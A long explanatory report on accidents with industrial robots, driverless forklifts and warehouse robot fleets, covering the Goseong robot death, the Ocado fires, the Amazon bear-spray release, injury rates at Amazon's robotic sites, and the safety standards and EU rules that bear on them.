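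The system treated a clear sensor field as an open path, so the forklift could continue its job once the field cleared. The coordinator cleared it by pulling the plastic away, but he was still under the forks. The palletisers described earlier had the same fault, since clearing a blocked light beam could start them while someone was inside.

According to *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a slideshow version of the report in eLCOSH, an online library of safety documents, the forklift had an emergency stop button and a rope pull on each side, and a sticker warning people not to work under raised forks. The coordinator could make the machine safe, but he had to remember to do it every time. Removing the strip was enough to silence the alarm, so a worker who skipped the emergency stop would usually still get the result they wanted.

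The FACE investigators recommended that employers copy the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own written procedures. They also recommended training workers on the specific hazards and using refresher courses and spot checks to make sure they follow the procedures every time. The first recommendation may mean that the plant's procedures left out the emergency stop, although the investigators did not say so directly. After the death, the company trained employees to use the emergency stop and to cut the strips off with a long-handled tool.

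The tool is probably the better of the two changes, because it keeps workers' bodies out from under the forks even if they forget to press the emergency stop. It also protects them if a mechanical fault makes the forks drop, which an emergency stop might not prevent.

The recommendations don't include having the manufacturer change the restart rule. The plant's managers could change procedures and training, but changing the rule would probably have required the manufacturer or installer, because it was part of the forklift's control system. The forklift could have required a manual reset whenever it stopped with its forks raised, while still restarting automatically after someone walked past. A sensor covering the space under the forks would have been another solution. Better pallet wrapping would have reduced the number of alarms.

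Layne cites this death among cases in which nobody had powered down or locked out the robot. Full lockout/tagout would have kept the forklift from driving off, but it takes too long for such a frequent job. An emergency stop is quicker and protects against both unexpected restarts and accidental commands. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) describes a demolition worker who was moving a power cable when the remote control on his waist bumped against his machine. He had not put the machine in emergency stop mode, so it moved and pinned him against a wall.

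### A second vehicle, and changes of mode

At 9:30 a.m. on 12 June 2021, an employee was working on an AGV when a second one approached and hit him with its forks, breaking his leg. OSHA's summary, relayed in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, gives few other details. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview* copies a severe injury report from a Missouri plant with the same date and a very similar injury. That report almost certainly describes the same accident, and it adds that the first AGV had stalled.

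Locking off the stalled vehicle's power would not have protected him from the second vehicle. Someone needed to close that part of the route. Fleet software can usually keep vehicles from running into each other, but it doesn't track a person kneeling beside one. The second vehicle's sensors should have detected him, and neither account explains why they did not stop it in time.

Closing the route would have been the reverse of the change at the tile site, which suggests that closing an area and opening one need different permissions. Any worker should be able to close an area at once, for example with a button on the stalled vehicle or a call to the control room. Someone should have to confirm that the area is empty before it is reopened.

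Other injuries happened when people switched a vehicle between manual and automatic control. In August 2017, a worker in Ennis, Texas, switched a laser-guided vehicle to manual mode, got off, and was pinched between it and a conveyor, according to RecallCheck's *Tamko Building Products*. The worker may have thought manual mode would keep the vehicle still.

On 12 December 2020, a warehouse truck hit a storage rack while someone was switching it from manual to automatic operation. Trucks of this type ran automatically in the aisles but needed drivers to reach them. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's most interesting cases*, the truck was moving at only 5 miles per hour, but the impact brought down a 231-foot racking system holding 1.5 million pounds of goods. The collapse killed a worker 200 feet away. No stop field around the truck could have protected someone at that distance. Barriers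 in front of the rack uprights, or a rule requiring drivers to change modes well away from the racks, might have helped.

None of these accounts mentions a quota or time pressure. The vehicles' movement caused the injuries, but the records are too short to rule out haste as a reason someone skipped a step.

Keyword searches can miss cases like these. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 AGV accident is in OSHA's list of accidents with the keyword "Robot", although the list covers both years. The severe injury reports from Grandview, Ennis and Arlington all list the source of injury under a catch-all category of handling machinery.

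### Standards and the law

The main international standard for these vehicles is ISO 3691-4, which ISO first published in 2020 and revised in 2023. It covers the vehicle and the area where it runs. The system that detects people has to reach performance level d, the second-highest reliability grade. A normal route needs at least half a metre of clear space on each side so a person can get out of the way. Where there is less space, or the sensors can't fully protect people, the company has to treat the area as a hazard zone and take extra measures.

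A narrow gap between pallets would usually fail the half-metre test, so this standard could have drawn attention to the danger at the tile site if it had existed in 2019, but only if someone had applied the test again when they edited the map. A company that checks its zones only at installation could make the same mistake today.

The American R15.08 standard, from the same industry association as R15.06, covers mobile platforms that carry a robot arm and vehicles that plan their own paths. Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers, and Part 2 (2023) is for the companies that design and install the whole system. The association planned a third part for users.

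An older American standard, B56.5, covers ordinary AGVs. The 2019 edition, as quoted by Weekly Safety, restricts modifications that "may affect the capacity, stability, or safe operation" of the vehicle. Opening an excluded zone clearly affects safe operation, but the clause refers to modifications to the vehicle, and a planner who edits a map in the central software might not see that as one. The standard would be clearer if it named map changes.

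Washington State law addresses the forklift accident more directly, requiring employers to keep workers out from under the raised part of any powered industrial truck, loaded or empty. Federal OSHA has mostly had to rely on employers' general duty to remove recognised hazards. *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher*, an article in the materials-handling magazine MH&L News, reports that after an AGV fatally pinned a worker against racking in 2012, an OSHA spokesman found only a few earlier citations involving such vehicles, all under that general duty. The truck that brought down the racks in 2020 also led to a citation for one serious violation of the same duty.

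To issue such a citation, an inspector has to document that a hazard existed, that employees were exposed to it, that the employer knew or should have known about it, and that there was a feasible way to fix it. After a map change, the employer's knowledge could be the hardest of these to document. If one technician opened a zone and nobody else reviewed it, managers can say they didn't know. A log of who changed each zone and who approved it would weaken that defence, and it would give the approver a reason to check the floor before signing off.

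## A robot that gripped a worker: South Korea, 2023

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea killed a technician who was holding a box. The robot most likely moved because its sensor had detected the box, much as the driverless forklift in Washington State moved because its path had become clear. News outlets around the world reported that the robot had mistaken the man for a box of peppers. A police officer rejected that explanation two days after the accident, but it is still the best-known version.

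### The accident in Goseong

The plant, in Goseong county, South Gyeongsang province, packs bell peppers and other vegetables for export. It had two pick-and-place robots, which lift boxes and put them on pallets. The man was in his forties and worked for a company that installs such robots. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, he was checking whether a robot's sensor worked at about 7:45 p.m. on 7 November. Forkliftaction's *South Korean robot kills worker, report* (2023) adds that a test run was due to follow. The robot's arm gripped him and pressed his face and chest against the conveyor belt, and he died in hospital.

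On 8 November police said they believed the sensor had misidentified the man as a box. The Korean news agency Yonhap reported this, and foreign outlets repeated it. *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (The Korea Times, 2023) said the robot "appears to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box".

The police account changed the next day. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the Goseong station, said the robot was a machine that "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", not an advanced one run by artificial intelligence. A second officer, who was not authorised to speak to reporters, said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the machine. The officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

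The second version is more credible because it draws on video, although it comes from an unnamed officer and gives only a likely trigger. The first version persists in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, where *インシデント 599* describes a robot that reportedly could not tell the man from the boxes it handled.

Police also said that early evidence suggested human error more than a machine fault, according to The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). Neither a court nor the labour ministry appears to have settled the question since. After a death at a Maeil Dairies plant in Pyeongtaek in 2022, prosecutors found too little evidence to charge the chief executive under South Korea's law on serious workplace accidents and attributed the death to worker negligence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident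 Charges*.

### What the sensor could detect

Police said the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, but the news reports don't give the type of sensor. It may have been a light beam across the conveyor, which registers any solid object that blocks it without identifying the object. If the man's body blocked the beam, the controller would have treated him as a box. The sensor may instead have been a camera with software that looks for the outline of a box, which could have correctly detected the box in his hands.

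Nothing in the police account suggests that the robot's program distinguished people from boxes, and without that distinction the robot could not have mistaken the worker for a box. The programs of the palletisers described earlier also lacked this distinction.

The wording matters because it affects which remedy seems right. If the robot had confused a man with a box, better recognition might have saved him. The plant's owner called for a "precise and safe" system, Citi Newsroom reported, but a more precise box detector would still have found the same box. The worker needed something to keep the arm still while he was within its reach.

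"Human error" doesn't explain much either, because checking sensors was the worker's job. The police statements don't mention a fence, an interlock or a scanner, so it is unclear whether any limit was in place or, if so, which one failed. They also don't mention a deadline, so there is no basis for blaming the pace of work.

He may not have needed the arm powered on. A technician can usually lock off the power to the motors, leave the sensor on, hold up a box and see whether the signal changes. If the arm has to pick something up for the check, a colleague can send a box along the conveyor while everyone watches from outside.

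The same advice followed an earlier accident in the same province. In April 2002, a transfer robot stopped on a press line that made monitor frames. A worker stepped between two presses to check a proximity sensor, and the robot started and threw his head against the upper die. The Korean accident study *재해사례연구 기계분야* listed the failure to cut the main power among the causes. It recommended lockout/tagout, a fence and an interlocked gate, all of which would have been just as useful in Goseong.

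### Finding the work and protecting people

A robot that works near people has to find the objects it handles, and it or another system has to detect anyone who might get hurt.

Even a perfect box detector doesn't detect people. If a man stands in front of it, it correctly reports a box when he is holding one and no box when he is empty-handed. During maintenance, a box may even be a sign of danger, because if the conveyor isn't delivering any, somebody probably put it there by hand.

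Failing to detect a person is also more serious than failing to detect a box, because someone may die, whereas a missed box delays the line by a few seconds. The designers of a person detector should therefore accept many needless stops to avoid one miss.

The controller also has to treat a failed person sensor differently from a failed box sensor. If a box sensor loses power and sends no signal, the robot waits, which is harmless. If the controller took a missing signal from a person sensor to mean that nobody was there, a dead sensor would let the arm run. Safety scanners therefore have to send a continuous "clear" signal. A broken wire, an internal fault or an object in the field interrupts the signal, and the machine stops.

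Such a scanner is deliberately simple. It doesn't classify what it detects, so it cannot put a person in the wrong category. Engineers can list most of the ways it might fail, such as a dirty window or a stuck output, and build in a check for each. It is separate from the software that picks boxes, so a bug in a new picking program shouldn't disable the scanner. Because its parts are few and well understood, a manufacturer can calculate how often it will fail dangerously and get it rated.

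The drawback is that a scanner stops the robot for a box as readily as for a leg. A palletising cell has to let boxes in, so designers either leave an opening too small for a person or briefly suspend the light curtain while a load passes. Both methods can fail, which is one reason engineers would like a sensor that can distinguish people from goods.

### One miss in 1,000

A learned detector is a program trained on many example images instead of one that follows rules someone wrote. Suppose a detector misses a person in one of every 1,000 encounters. How good is that for a function that has to stop a robot?

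Performance level d, the grade that the standard for driverless vehicles requires for detecting people, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The detector's figure is per encounter, so the comparison depends on how often people come near the robot:

dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a miss

| How often a person comes near | Dangerous misses per hour | Multiple of the level d limit |
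|---|---|---|
| 10 times an hour | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Once an hour | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Once per eight-hour shift | 0.000125 | 125 |
| Once per 1,000 hours | 0.000001 | 1 |

At ten encounters an hour, the detector would miss someone about every 100 hours. It would meet the limit only if a person came near no more than once per 1,000 hours, or about every six months on a single shift. To meet the limit at ten encounters an hour, it could miss no more than one person in ten million.

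The calculation assumes that every encounter calls for a stop, that nothing else would stop the robot, and that a miss lasts for the whole encounter. A miss can last that long because the same obstacle can hide a person in image after image. A man crouching behind a stack of boxes, for example, is hard to see in all 20 images taken in a row. If the misses were independent, the detector would very rarely miss someone in 20 images in a row, and detecting the person in just one of the many images the camera takes each second would be enough.

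For the same reason, a second camera is only a limited help. Two detectors that each miss one person in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were unrelated. At ten encounters an hour, that is still ten times the limit, and the actual rate may be higher because poor light can make both detectors fail at once.

Testing is the harder problem. If a detector has no misses in a trial, the upper limit on its miss rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of encounters. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Showing that it is below one in ten million takes about 30 million, or more than nine years of testing at one encounter every ten seconds, day and night. The encounters would also have to resemble those in the factory, and a retrained model might need a new test.

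The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned detector, because the hourly rating mainly measures how often parts fail, and a detector can miss someone even when all its parts work. Scanners also have blind spots that their ratings leave out. But an engineer can mark a scanner's plane on a drawing and design around it, while nobody can fully list the postures, clothes and lighting in which a learned detector will fail.

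### The argument over learned person-detection

The case for learned detection rests on accidents that simple sensors didn't prevent. An overhead camera might have detected the coordinator kneeling under the forks in Washington State, or Regina Elsea standing beyond the light curtain at Ajin. It could also distinguish a head from a hand and let the arm run faster when only a hand is near. With fewer needless stops, workers would have less reason to bypass the guard.

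Michael Bearman disagrees in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), arguing that AI can make a warehouse more efficient but should not be what keeps people safe. European legislators see some of the same weaknesses. In a regulation adopted in 2026, the European Union lists unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, bias and a lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI systems. Bias could physically endanger people in a warehouse, because a detector trained mostly on standing adults may be worse at finding someone who is kneeling or who uses a wheelchair.

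"Never" seems too strong. Detecting people in uniform high-visibility clothing with a fixed camera in a well-lit cell is much easier than detecting people from a vehicle that roams a warehouse, and the fixed camera's maker might eventually collect enough evidence to justify relying on it alone. For now, the arithmetic supports Bearman's position wherever the learned detector would be the only protection.

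The choice is easier if engineers limit what the camera detector can do. They can wire the system so that the robot stops when either the scanner or the camera detects someone. If the camera misses a person, the scanner still protects them, and a false alarm only delays work. But if the camera can overrule the scanner, it removes that protection whenever it mistakes a person for a box. A camera with that power needs evidence of its reliability as strong as the evidence for the scanner's.

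Even with the safer arrangement, people who know that a camera is monitoring the area may stand closer to the robot or remove other guards, just as trust in the scanners may have led someone to open the excluded zone at the tile site.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Some older guides give 14 January, which the EU later corrected (IBF Solutions). Machines placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 stay under the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025), so the regulation won't apply to most robots already in factories.

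Manufacturers may assess their own compliance for many machines. The regulation requires an outside body to do the assessment before sale for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and for machines that contain such systems.

The phrase "self-evolving" fits most person detectors poorly, because they stop learning before anyone installs them. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, reads it as covering behaviour "learned continuously or during training", which would include these fixed models. That reading is more sensible for safety, since a model that never changes can still miss people. But it is one consultancy's interpretation, and a narrower one would exclude most current detectors from the rule.

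In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups warned that people might interpret and apply some of the requirements differently. According to IBF Solutions, they wanted the AI provisions postponed by at least 24 months.

They got the law rearranged, but the regulation itself was not delayed. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a machine's safety component that uses machine learning would also have had to meet the full rules for "high-risk" systems. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moves most of those requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the AI concerned in its explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

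The European Commission must now write detailed requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on training data, accuracy, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on standards approved under the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime, according to EUROGIP. For up to 18 months, assessors may therefore have to judge learned detectors without detailed rules written for AI in machines. Neither law sets a maximum rate at which a detector may miss people.

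The amended AI Act also distinguishes between detecting people and detecting boxes. A component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which would include a learned person detector but not a learned box detector. The European Union also counts a component as safety-related if its failure or malfunction endangers people, which could include some box detectors. But according to the later police account, the sensor in Goseong worked correctly, so the law's ordinary requirements for guards and protective devices would have mattered more there than its provisions on AI.

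## Fires and chemical release in robot fleets: Ocado and Amazon

In December 2018 a can of bear repellent burst in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey and sent 24 workers to hospital. Two months later, a fire that began at a robot's charger destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, England. No robot struck anyone in either case. Speed caps and stop fields would have done little to prevent either accident, because they limit how a single robot moves, and the danger came from what was around the robots.

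### A warehouse without aisles

The Andover warehouse belonged to Ocado, a British company that sells groceries online and supplies its warehouse technology to other supermarkets. Ocado stacks its bins in a solid block, called a grid, without the aisles that forklifts use in an ordinary warehouse. Robots drive across the top of the grid and lift out the bins they need.

Andover had two grids, one chilled and one at room temperature, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019). People were not meant to enter them. The report puts the number of robots at over 500, but the authority's follow-up report, *Presentation* (2019), puts it at over 1,000.

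At Ocado, a central traffic program assigns the robots jobs and routes over a private wireless network and avoids sending two robots to the same spot at once. Amazon's Hercules robot, which carries whole shelves to workers, makes many of its own decisions about how to move but takes overall direction from central planning software, according to Amazon. In both systems, the software has no data on how flammable a bin is or what a can contains unless someone adds it.

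Packing bins together saves the floor space that aisles would take up, but the gaps that aisles leave between racks can slow a fire and let firefighters reach it.

### The Andover fire

The fire started at 1:41 a.m. on 5 February 2019, when electricity arced as a robot charged at the edge of the room-temperature grid. Ocado, its insurer FM Global and the local fire service concluded that a fault in the charging unit had set fire to the robot's plastic lid, Euronews (2019) reported.

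The building had a system that samples the air for smoke, but it failed to detect the fire. An engineer noticed the flames at 2:15. Staff tried to put them out without calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, and staff then turned them off for five minutes. They turned the water back on and called the fire service only when they realised the fire was still burning, about an hour after ignition.

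By then the fire was deep in the stacked goods, where crews could not reach it. Hampshire's firefighters and six other fire services fought it for four days with hoses, foam and a high-pressure lance, but could not save the building. Sharecast News reported that nearby residents had to leave their homes because of fears that a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia might ignite.

Ocado's early statements were too optimistic. The company said on the first day, in *Incident at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019), that "all relevant safety measures were carried out as planned". The next morning it admitted in *Incident continued at Andover CFC* (2019) that the fire "was not contained as we believed". The fire service's timeline, which draws on security video, contradicts the first statement.

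The warehouse had handled more than 30,000 orders a week, about 10 percent of Ocado's capacity, and the fire cost the company £94.1 million that year, according to The Independent's *Ocado slumps to £215m losses after fire destroys robot warehouse*. Nobody was reported hurt, but roughly 400 of the warehouse's 850 workers were at risk of losing their jobs.

### Whether the sprinklers could have held it

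The fire authority's July report says the fire grew significantly while the sprinklers were off, and that the shutdown was a significant factor in their failure to work as designed. BAFSA, the trade association for British sprinkler companies, argues that sprinklers left running could have kept the fire small for many hours.

The September report seems to contradict this, as it states that it is "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented". However, that report mainly assesses the firefighters' work, and its conclusion takes the earlier delay and the shutdown as given. The building was probably beyond saving by the time crews arrived, but that doesn't show whether it would have survived if staff had called at 2:15 and left the water on.

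BAFSA has an obvious interest in the answer, and the fire authority used its July report to reaffirm its policy in favour of sprinklers. The sprinklers started 45 minutes after ignition, so the fire may already have been spreading below the top of the grid, where water from above does not reach it well. The five minutes clearly made things worse, but the half hour before anyone knew about the fire and the half hour before anyone called the fire service may have mattered more.

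Ocado's remedies included removing the plastic lids from its robots, which caused no loss of efficiency, and adding smoke detectors, according to Logistics Manager. It also planned to put heat sensors in the room-temperature grids, the type in which the fire had started. The chilled grids already had them. The faulty model of charger was in use only at Andover.

### Three robots collide at Erith

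On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started another fire. About 800 staff left before the fire brigade arrived, and nobody was reported injured. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the brigade was called at 12:42, and about 100 firefighters had the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning.

This time the fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid. In its *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), Ocado credited its fire measures, many of them introduced after a safety review in 2019. That is plausible, but this fire also differed from the earlier one in other ways. Staff evacuated promptly, and the statement mentions no interruption to the sprinklers. The brigade still needed more than 13 hours to control the fire, which it described as "very deep seated", so fires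 in this kind of storage remained hard to reach.

Ocado's results for the year, *Final Results* (2022), summarise an independent report on the cause, which found a "highly unusual and unlikely collision", the only one of its type in billions of moves by that series of robot. Ocado modified the series to prevent a repeat and said that its newer model could not collide in this way. It did not say what led to the collision. Because Ocado responded by modifying the robots, the flaw probably lay at least partly in their design, not only in the traffic program.

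In the same results, Ocado put the damage and other direct costs at around £10 million and the operating losses at around another £10 million, about half of which it expected insurance to cover. It also reported that the site closed fully for two weeks, whereas according to the July statement the site was "operational" again after two days, with orders leaving from its delivery depot.

### Bear repellent at Robbinsville

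On 5 December 2018, a nine-ounce can of bear repellent discharged on the third floor of Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. The spray's active ingredient is capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. Fifty-four workers had trouble breathing and felt burning in their eyes and throats, according to Nieto-Munoz's *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (2018). Twenty-four went to hospital, including a woman in critical condition whom officials expected to recover fully.

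There are at least three accounts of how the can burst:

- It fell off a shelf, as Morris (2018), in *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital*, reported on the day.
- An "automated machine" punctured it. This came from officials in the township, and Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, repeated it under a headline that blamed a robot.
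- It came out of its packaging and may have discharged when it pressed against safety fencing. Amazon gave this explanation months later, according to Gizmodo's *After Bear Repellent Incident, Amazon Plans to Store Some Hazardous Products*.

Amazon had reason to play down the robot's part, but its version is the most specific and the only one that followed a longer investigation. It also fits an incident earlier in 2018, when a can ruptured at an Amazon warehouse in Indiana. A worker there described the packaging as "a clamshell that pops open when you pick it up", according to Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn’t its first*.

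The second and third accounts could both be true. A robot carrying a shelf past a fence could have crushed a loose can that stuck out, without leaving its route, but this is a guess. OSHA opened an investigation that it said could take up to six months, but it does not appear to have published a finding on the cause. Automation was probably involved, but the available evidence does not establish that a robot punctured the can.

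The robot's role is clearer in an earlier case. In 2015, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in Haslet, Texas, reportedly ran over a can of bear repellent and released its contents. A person might have done the same by stepping on the can, but would be more likely to notice it and pick it up.

### Dangers outside a robot's own limits

The robot at Andover was at its charger when the fire started. No account of Robbinsville describes a robot going too fast or entering a forbidden area. An inspector who checked each robot's speed, route and brakes might have passed them all, because those checks don't cover a flammable lid beside thousands of bins or a pressurised can in weak packaging.

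Erith fits this pattern less well, since a traffic program is meant to keep robots apart. But a collision between three small robots would normally mean some broken robots and a delay. This one became an emergency for 800 people because the robots were on top of a dense block of goods that could burn.

Rare faults also happen more often in a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 robots each make five moves a minute for 20 hours a day. Together they make 6 million moves a day, or about 2.2 billion a year. A fault that happens once in two billion moves would occur about once a year. One fault in "billions of moves" is therefore much less reassuring for a company that plans to open many such warehouses than it is for a single robot.

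Crowding also makes collisions harder to avoid. A grid with 500 robots has about 125,000 pairs that could collide, and a grid with 1,000 has about 500,000. The traffic-control program then has about four times as many possible conflicts to prevent, and when one robot stops unexpectedly, others are closer behind it. The number of collisions need not rise fourfold, because good traffic control keeps nearly all of these pairs apart.

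Companies can't easily find such faults through physical tests. The Engineer reports that Amazon simulates a whole building before it opens, because testing 5,000 real robots is impractical. "When a building goes up, we know it is going to work," said Joe Quinlivan, an Amazon executive. Simulation is a good way to find traffic jams, but it would reveal a fire risk only if the engineers had included faulty chargers, burning lids and leaking cans in the model.

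### What limits on a whole fleet would cost

Fleet-level limits apply to the whole warehouse. They set how many robots may work in an area, what may be stored beneath them, and when all of them must stop. The costs below are illustrative, but some limits appear to be much cheaper than others.

Two fire breaks, each three metres wide, could divide a grid the size of Andover's into four. They would take up 591 of its 9,600 square metres, or about 6 percent of the storage. If a fire didn't cross them, it would destroy at most a quarter of the grid. A fire engineer would have to work out how wide the breaks need to be. The robots would also need crossings, which would become bottlenecks if they were narrow and could carry the fire over if they were wide. Fire-resistant walls below the tracks would take less space but would do nothing about burning robots on top.

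**Spacing.** If robots one metre long travel at 2 metres per second with one-metre gaps between them, 60 pass a given point each minute. Widening the gaps to three metres cuts this to 30. The loss is that large only where a lane is full, so a company could require wide gaps in quiet areas with almost no loss of traffic. But the busy areas are also where a collision is most likely to involve a third robot.

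Moving the chargers behind a fire-resistant wall means longer trips for the robots. If each trip takes an extra minute and a robot charges ten times a day, it loses ten minutes out of 20 working hours, or less than 1 percent. That loss seems well worth accepting for a fleet like Andover's, where the fire began at a charger beside the stored goods.

If Andover ran around the clock, its 30,000 orders a week would come to about 180 an hour. An automatic halt that stopped everything for half an hour because of one false alarm a week would delay about 90 orders, or 0.3 percent. The halt should also take effect when a robot loses its wireless connection, since a fire can damage the network that carries the stop command.

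However, stopping the robots would not have put out the fire at Andover. An alarm that also called the fire service would have helped more, provided it detected the fire, and so would a rule against closing the sprinkler valve without a fire officer's approval. The rule would not affect normal operations, but it could lead to more water damage after a false alarm, which is probably why staff want to be able to turn sprinklers off. Even so, an hour of unnecessary water would do much less damage than a fire that destroys the warehouse.

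After the Robbinsville accident, Amazon moved to segregate dangerous goods. It reclassified bear repellent as more dangerous and stopped robots from handling it, according to Business Insider. It also introduced a fee for sellers who send in dangerous items such as aerosols and lithium-ion batteries. For the most hazardous products, it planned separate warehouses with special sprinklers and extra training, starting with one in Mississippi. Amazon had begun developing these warehouses before the accident.

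Orders from the new warehouses travel only by ground, so some customers wait longer. Less hazardous chemicals stayed in the ordinary warehouses, so the limit depends on Amazon classifying each product correctly. It had apparently failed to do this with bear repellent, despite the release in Texas three years earlier. Amazon added manual checks when goods arrive and when workers shelve them. These checks could catch a can in broken packaging, but they give workers another task for each item.

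## Injury rates in Amazon's robotic warehouses

Amazon has long run some US warehouses where workers walk to the shelves and others where robots carry the shelves to the workers. Because Amazon manages both kinds and files injury figures for its sites, researchers can compare the two directly. Their results seem to conflict. Journalists and a union coalition found more serious injuries at the robotic sites, while three academics found 40 percent fewer severe injuries there.

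### From walking to standing

In a traditional Amazon warehouse, a worker called a picker walks between shelves, collecting the items for each order. Robert Morua, a senior operations manager who began as a picker, told GeekWire, a technology news site, that he used to walk 20 miles a night. In a robotic warehouse, robots bring the shelves to a picker who stands at a fixed workstation. Such systems date from 1987, according to *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers* (2019), and by 2019 Amazon used more than 100,000 of these robots in 26 of its roughly 175 fulfilment centres.

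The robots remove most of the walking, which used to give pickers' arms and shoulders short breaks. *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Reveal, reports that pickers at the most common type of warehouse used to handle about 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds. At robotic sites, Amazon expected up to 400 an hour, or as often as one every 9 seconds. Kathleen Fagan, a doctor who inspected Amazon warehouses for OSHA, told Reveal that muscles get no rest when someone repeats a motion quickly and without a break.

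The robots make this pace possible, but managers decide whether to demand it. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, describes software that compares each worker's output, recorded by a handheld device, with a required pace. Workers told Reveal that managers wrote up people who missed their targets and could fire those who fell too far behind. A system that counts items per hour is locally optimising in the sense used earlier, because a sore shoulder affects the count only once it slows the worker down.

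In December 2015, OSHA warned Amazon about repeated bending and ten-hour standing shifts at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey, and recommended an extra rest break and rotating workers between jobs. Amazon later tried rotation at some sites and reported that injuries fell. But managers at many sites suspended measures to reduce strain at the busiest time of year. Half of the pilot sites stopped rotation during the week of Prime Day, Amazon's big summer sale, and five of six sites suspended a trial that closed off the highest and lowest shelves.

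### Two comparisons that found more injuries

Reveal obtained Amazon's internal injury records for more than 150 warehouses, covering each week from 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses that ship small and medium-sized items, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50 percent higher at sites with robots. Comparing sites of the same type matters because warehouses that handle heavy goods would probably have more injuries with or without robots.

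The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US labour unions, found a similar result in the figures Amazon sends to the government. According to OnLabor, a blog about labour law, the coalition counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, 54 percent more than at the other sites, which implies a rate of about 5.1 at those sites. At one warehouse, the injury rate nearly quadrupled after Amazon introduced robots.

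The coalition also surveyed almost 1,000 Amazon workers online in February 2021. *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the workers agreed robots had sped up the work and forced them into fast, repetitive movements. An online survey by a union group is likely to attract unhappy workers, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the responses are consistent with what a former senior safety manager at Amazon told Reveal: "We vastly underestimated the effects it was going to have on our associates."

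Neither comparison proves that the robots caused the extra injuries. When Reveal's findings came out, Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) noted that the numbers are correlational.

### A study that found fewer severe injuries

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, link warehouse robots to a 40 percent decrease in severe injuries and a 77 percent increase in non-severe ones. They used data from 2016 to 2020 on more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

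In the working-paper version of their study, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) name their method as difference-in-differences-in-differences. It compares changes in injury rates instead of levels, to separate the effect of the robots from other differences between the warehouses. Suppose a big sale raises the rate of minor injuries from 4 to 5 per 100 workers at traditional sites and from 7 to 10 at robotic ones. The robotic sites may have started higher because of an awkward layout, but the layout did not change during the sale. If nothing else changed differently between the two kinds of site, the extra rise of 2 per 100 workers is linked to the robots. A third subtraction can remove another influence, for example by using injuries that the faster pace should not affect as a comparison.

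Prime Day and the winter holidays are useful for such a test because they raise demand at every site at once, for reasons unrelated to any site's safety record. If robots hurt people by speeding up their work, strain injuries should rise most at robotic sites during these weeks. The researchers found that non-severe injuries at robotic warehouses rose sharply then, and concluded that the faster pace accounts for at least part of the 77 percent.

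The test is weakened because more than pace changes in a busy week. Reveal found that Amazon extended shifts from 10 to 12 hours or added extra shifts, and in one north-eastern region brought 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers into each robotic site. Amazon's safety staff called both the overtime and the new workers "high-risk situations". An injury rate based on hours worked accounts for the extra hours, but not for how tired workers are by the twelfth. If robotic sites took on proportionally more new workers than traditional ones, some of the difference comes from inexperience.

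Burtch and colleagues also read thousands of Reddit posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting" and better than a job at an older warehouse, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. But they reported much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the pick rate at traditional sites, and some described burnout or said they would "zone out".

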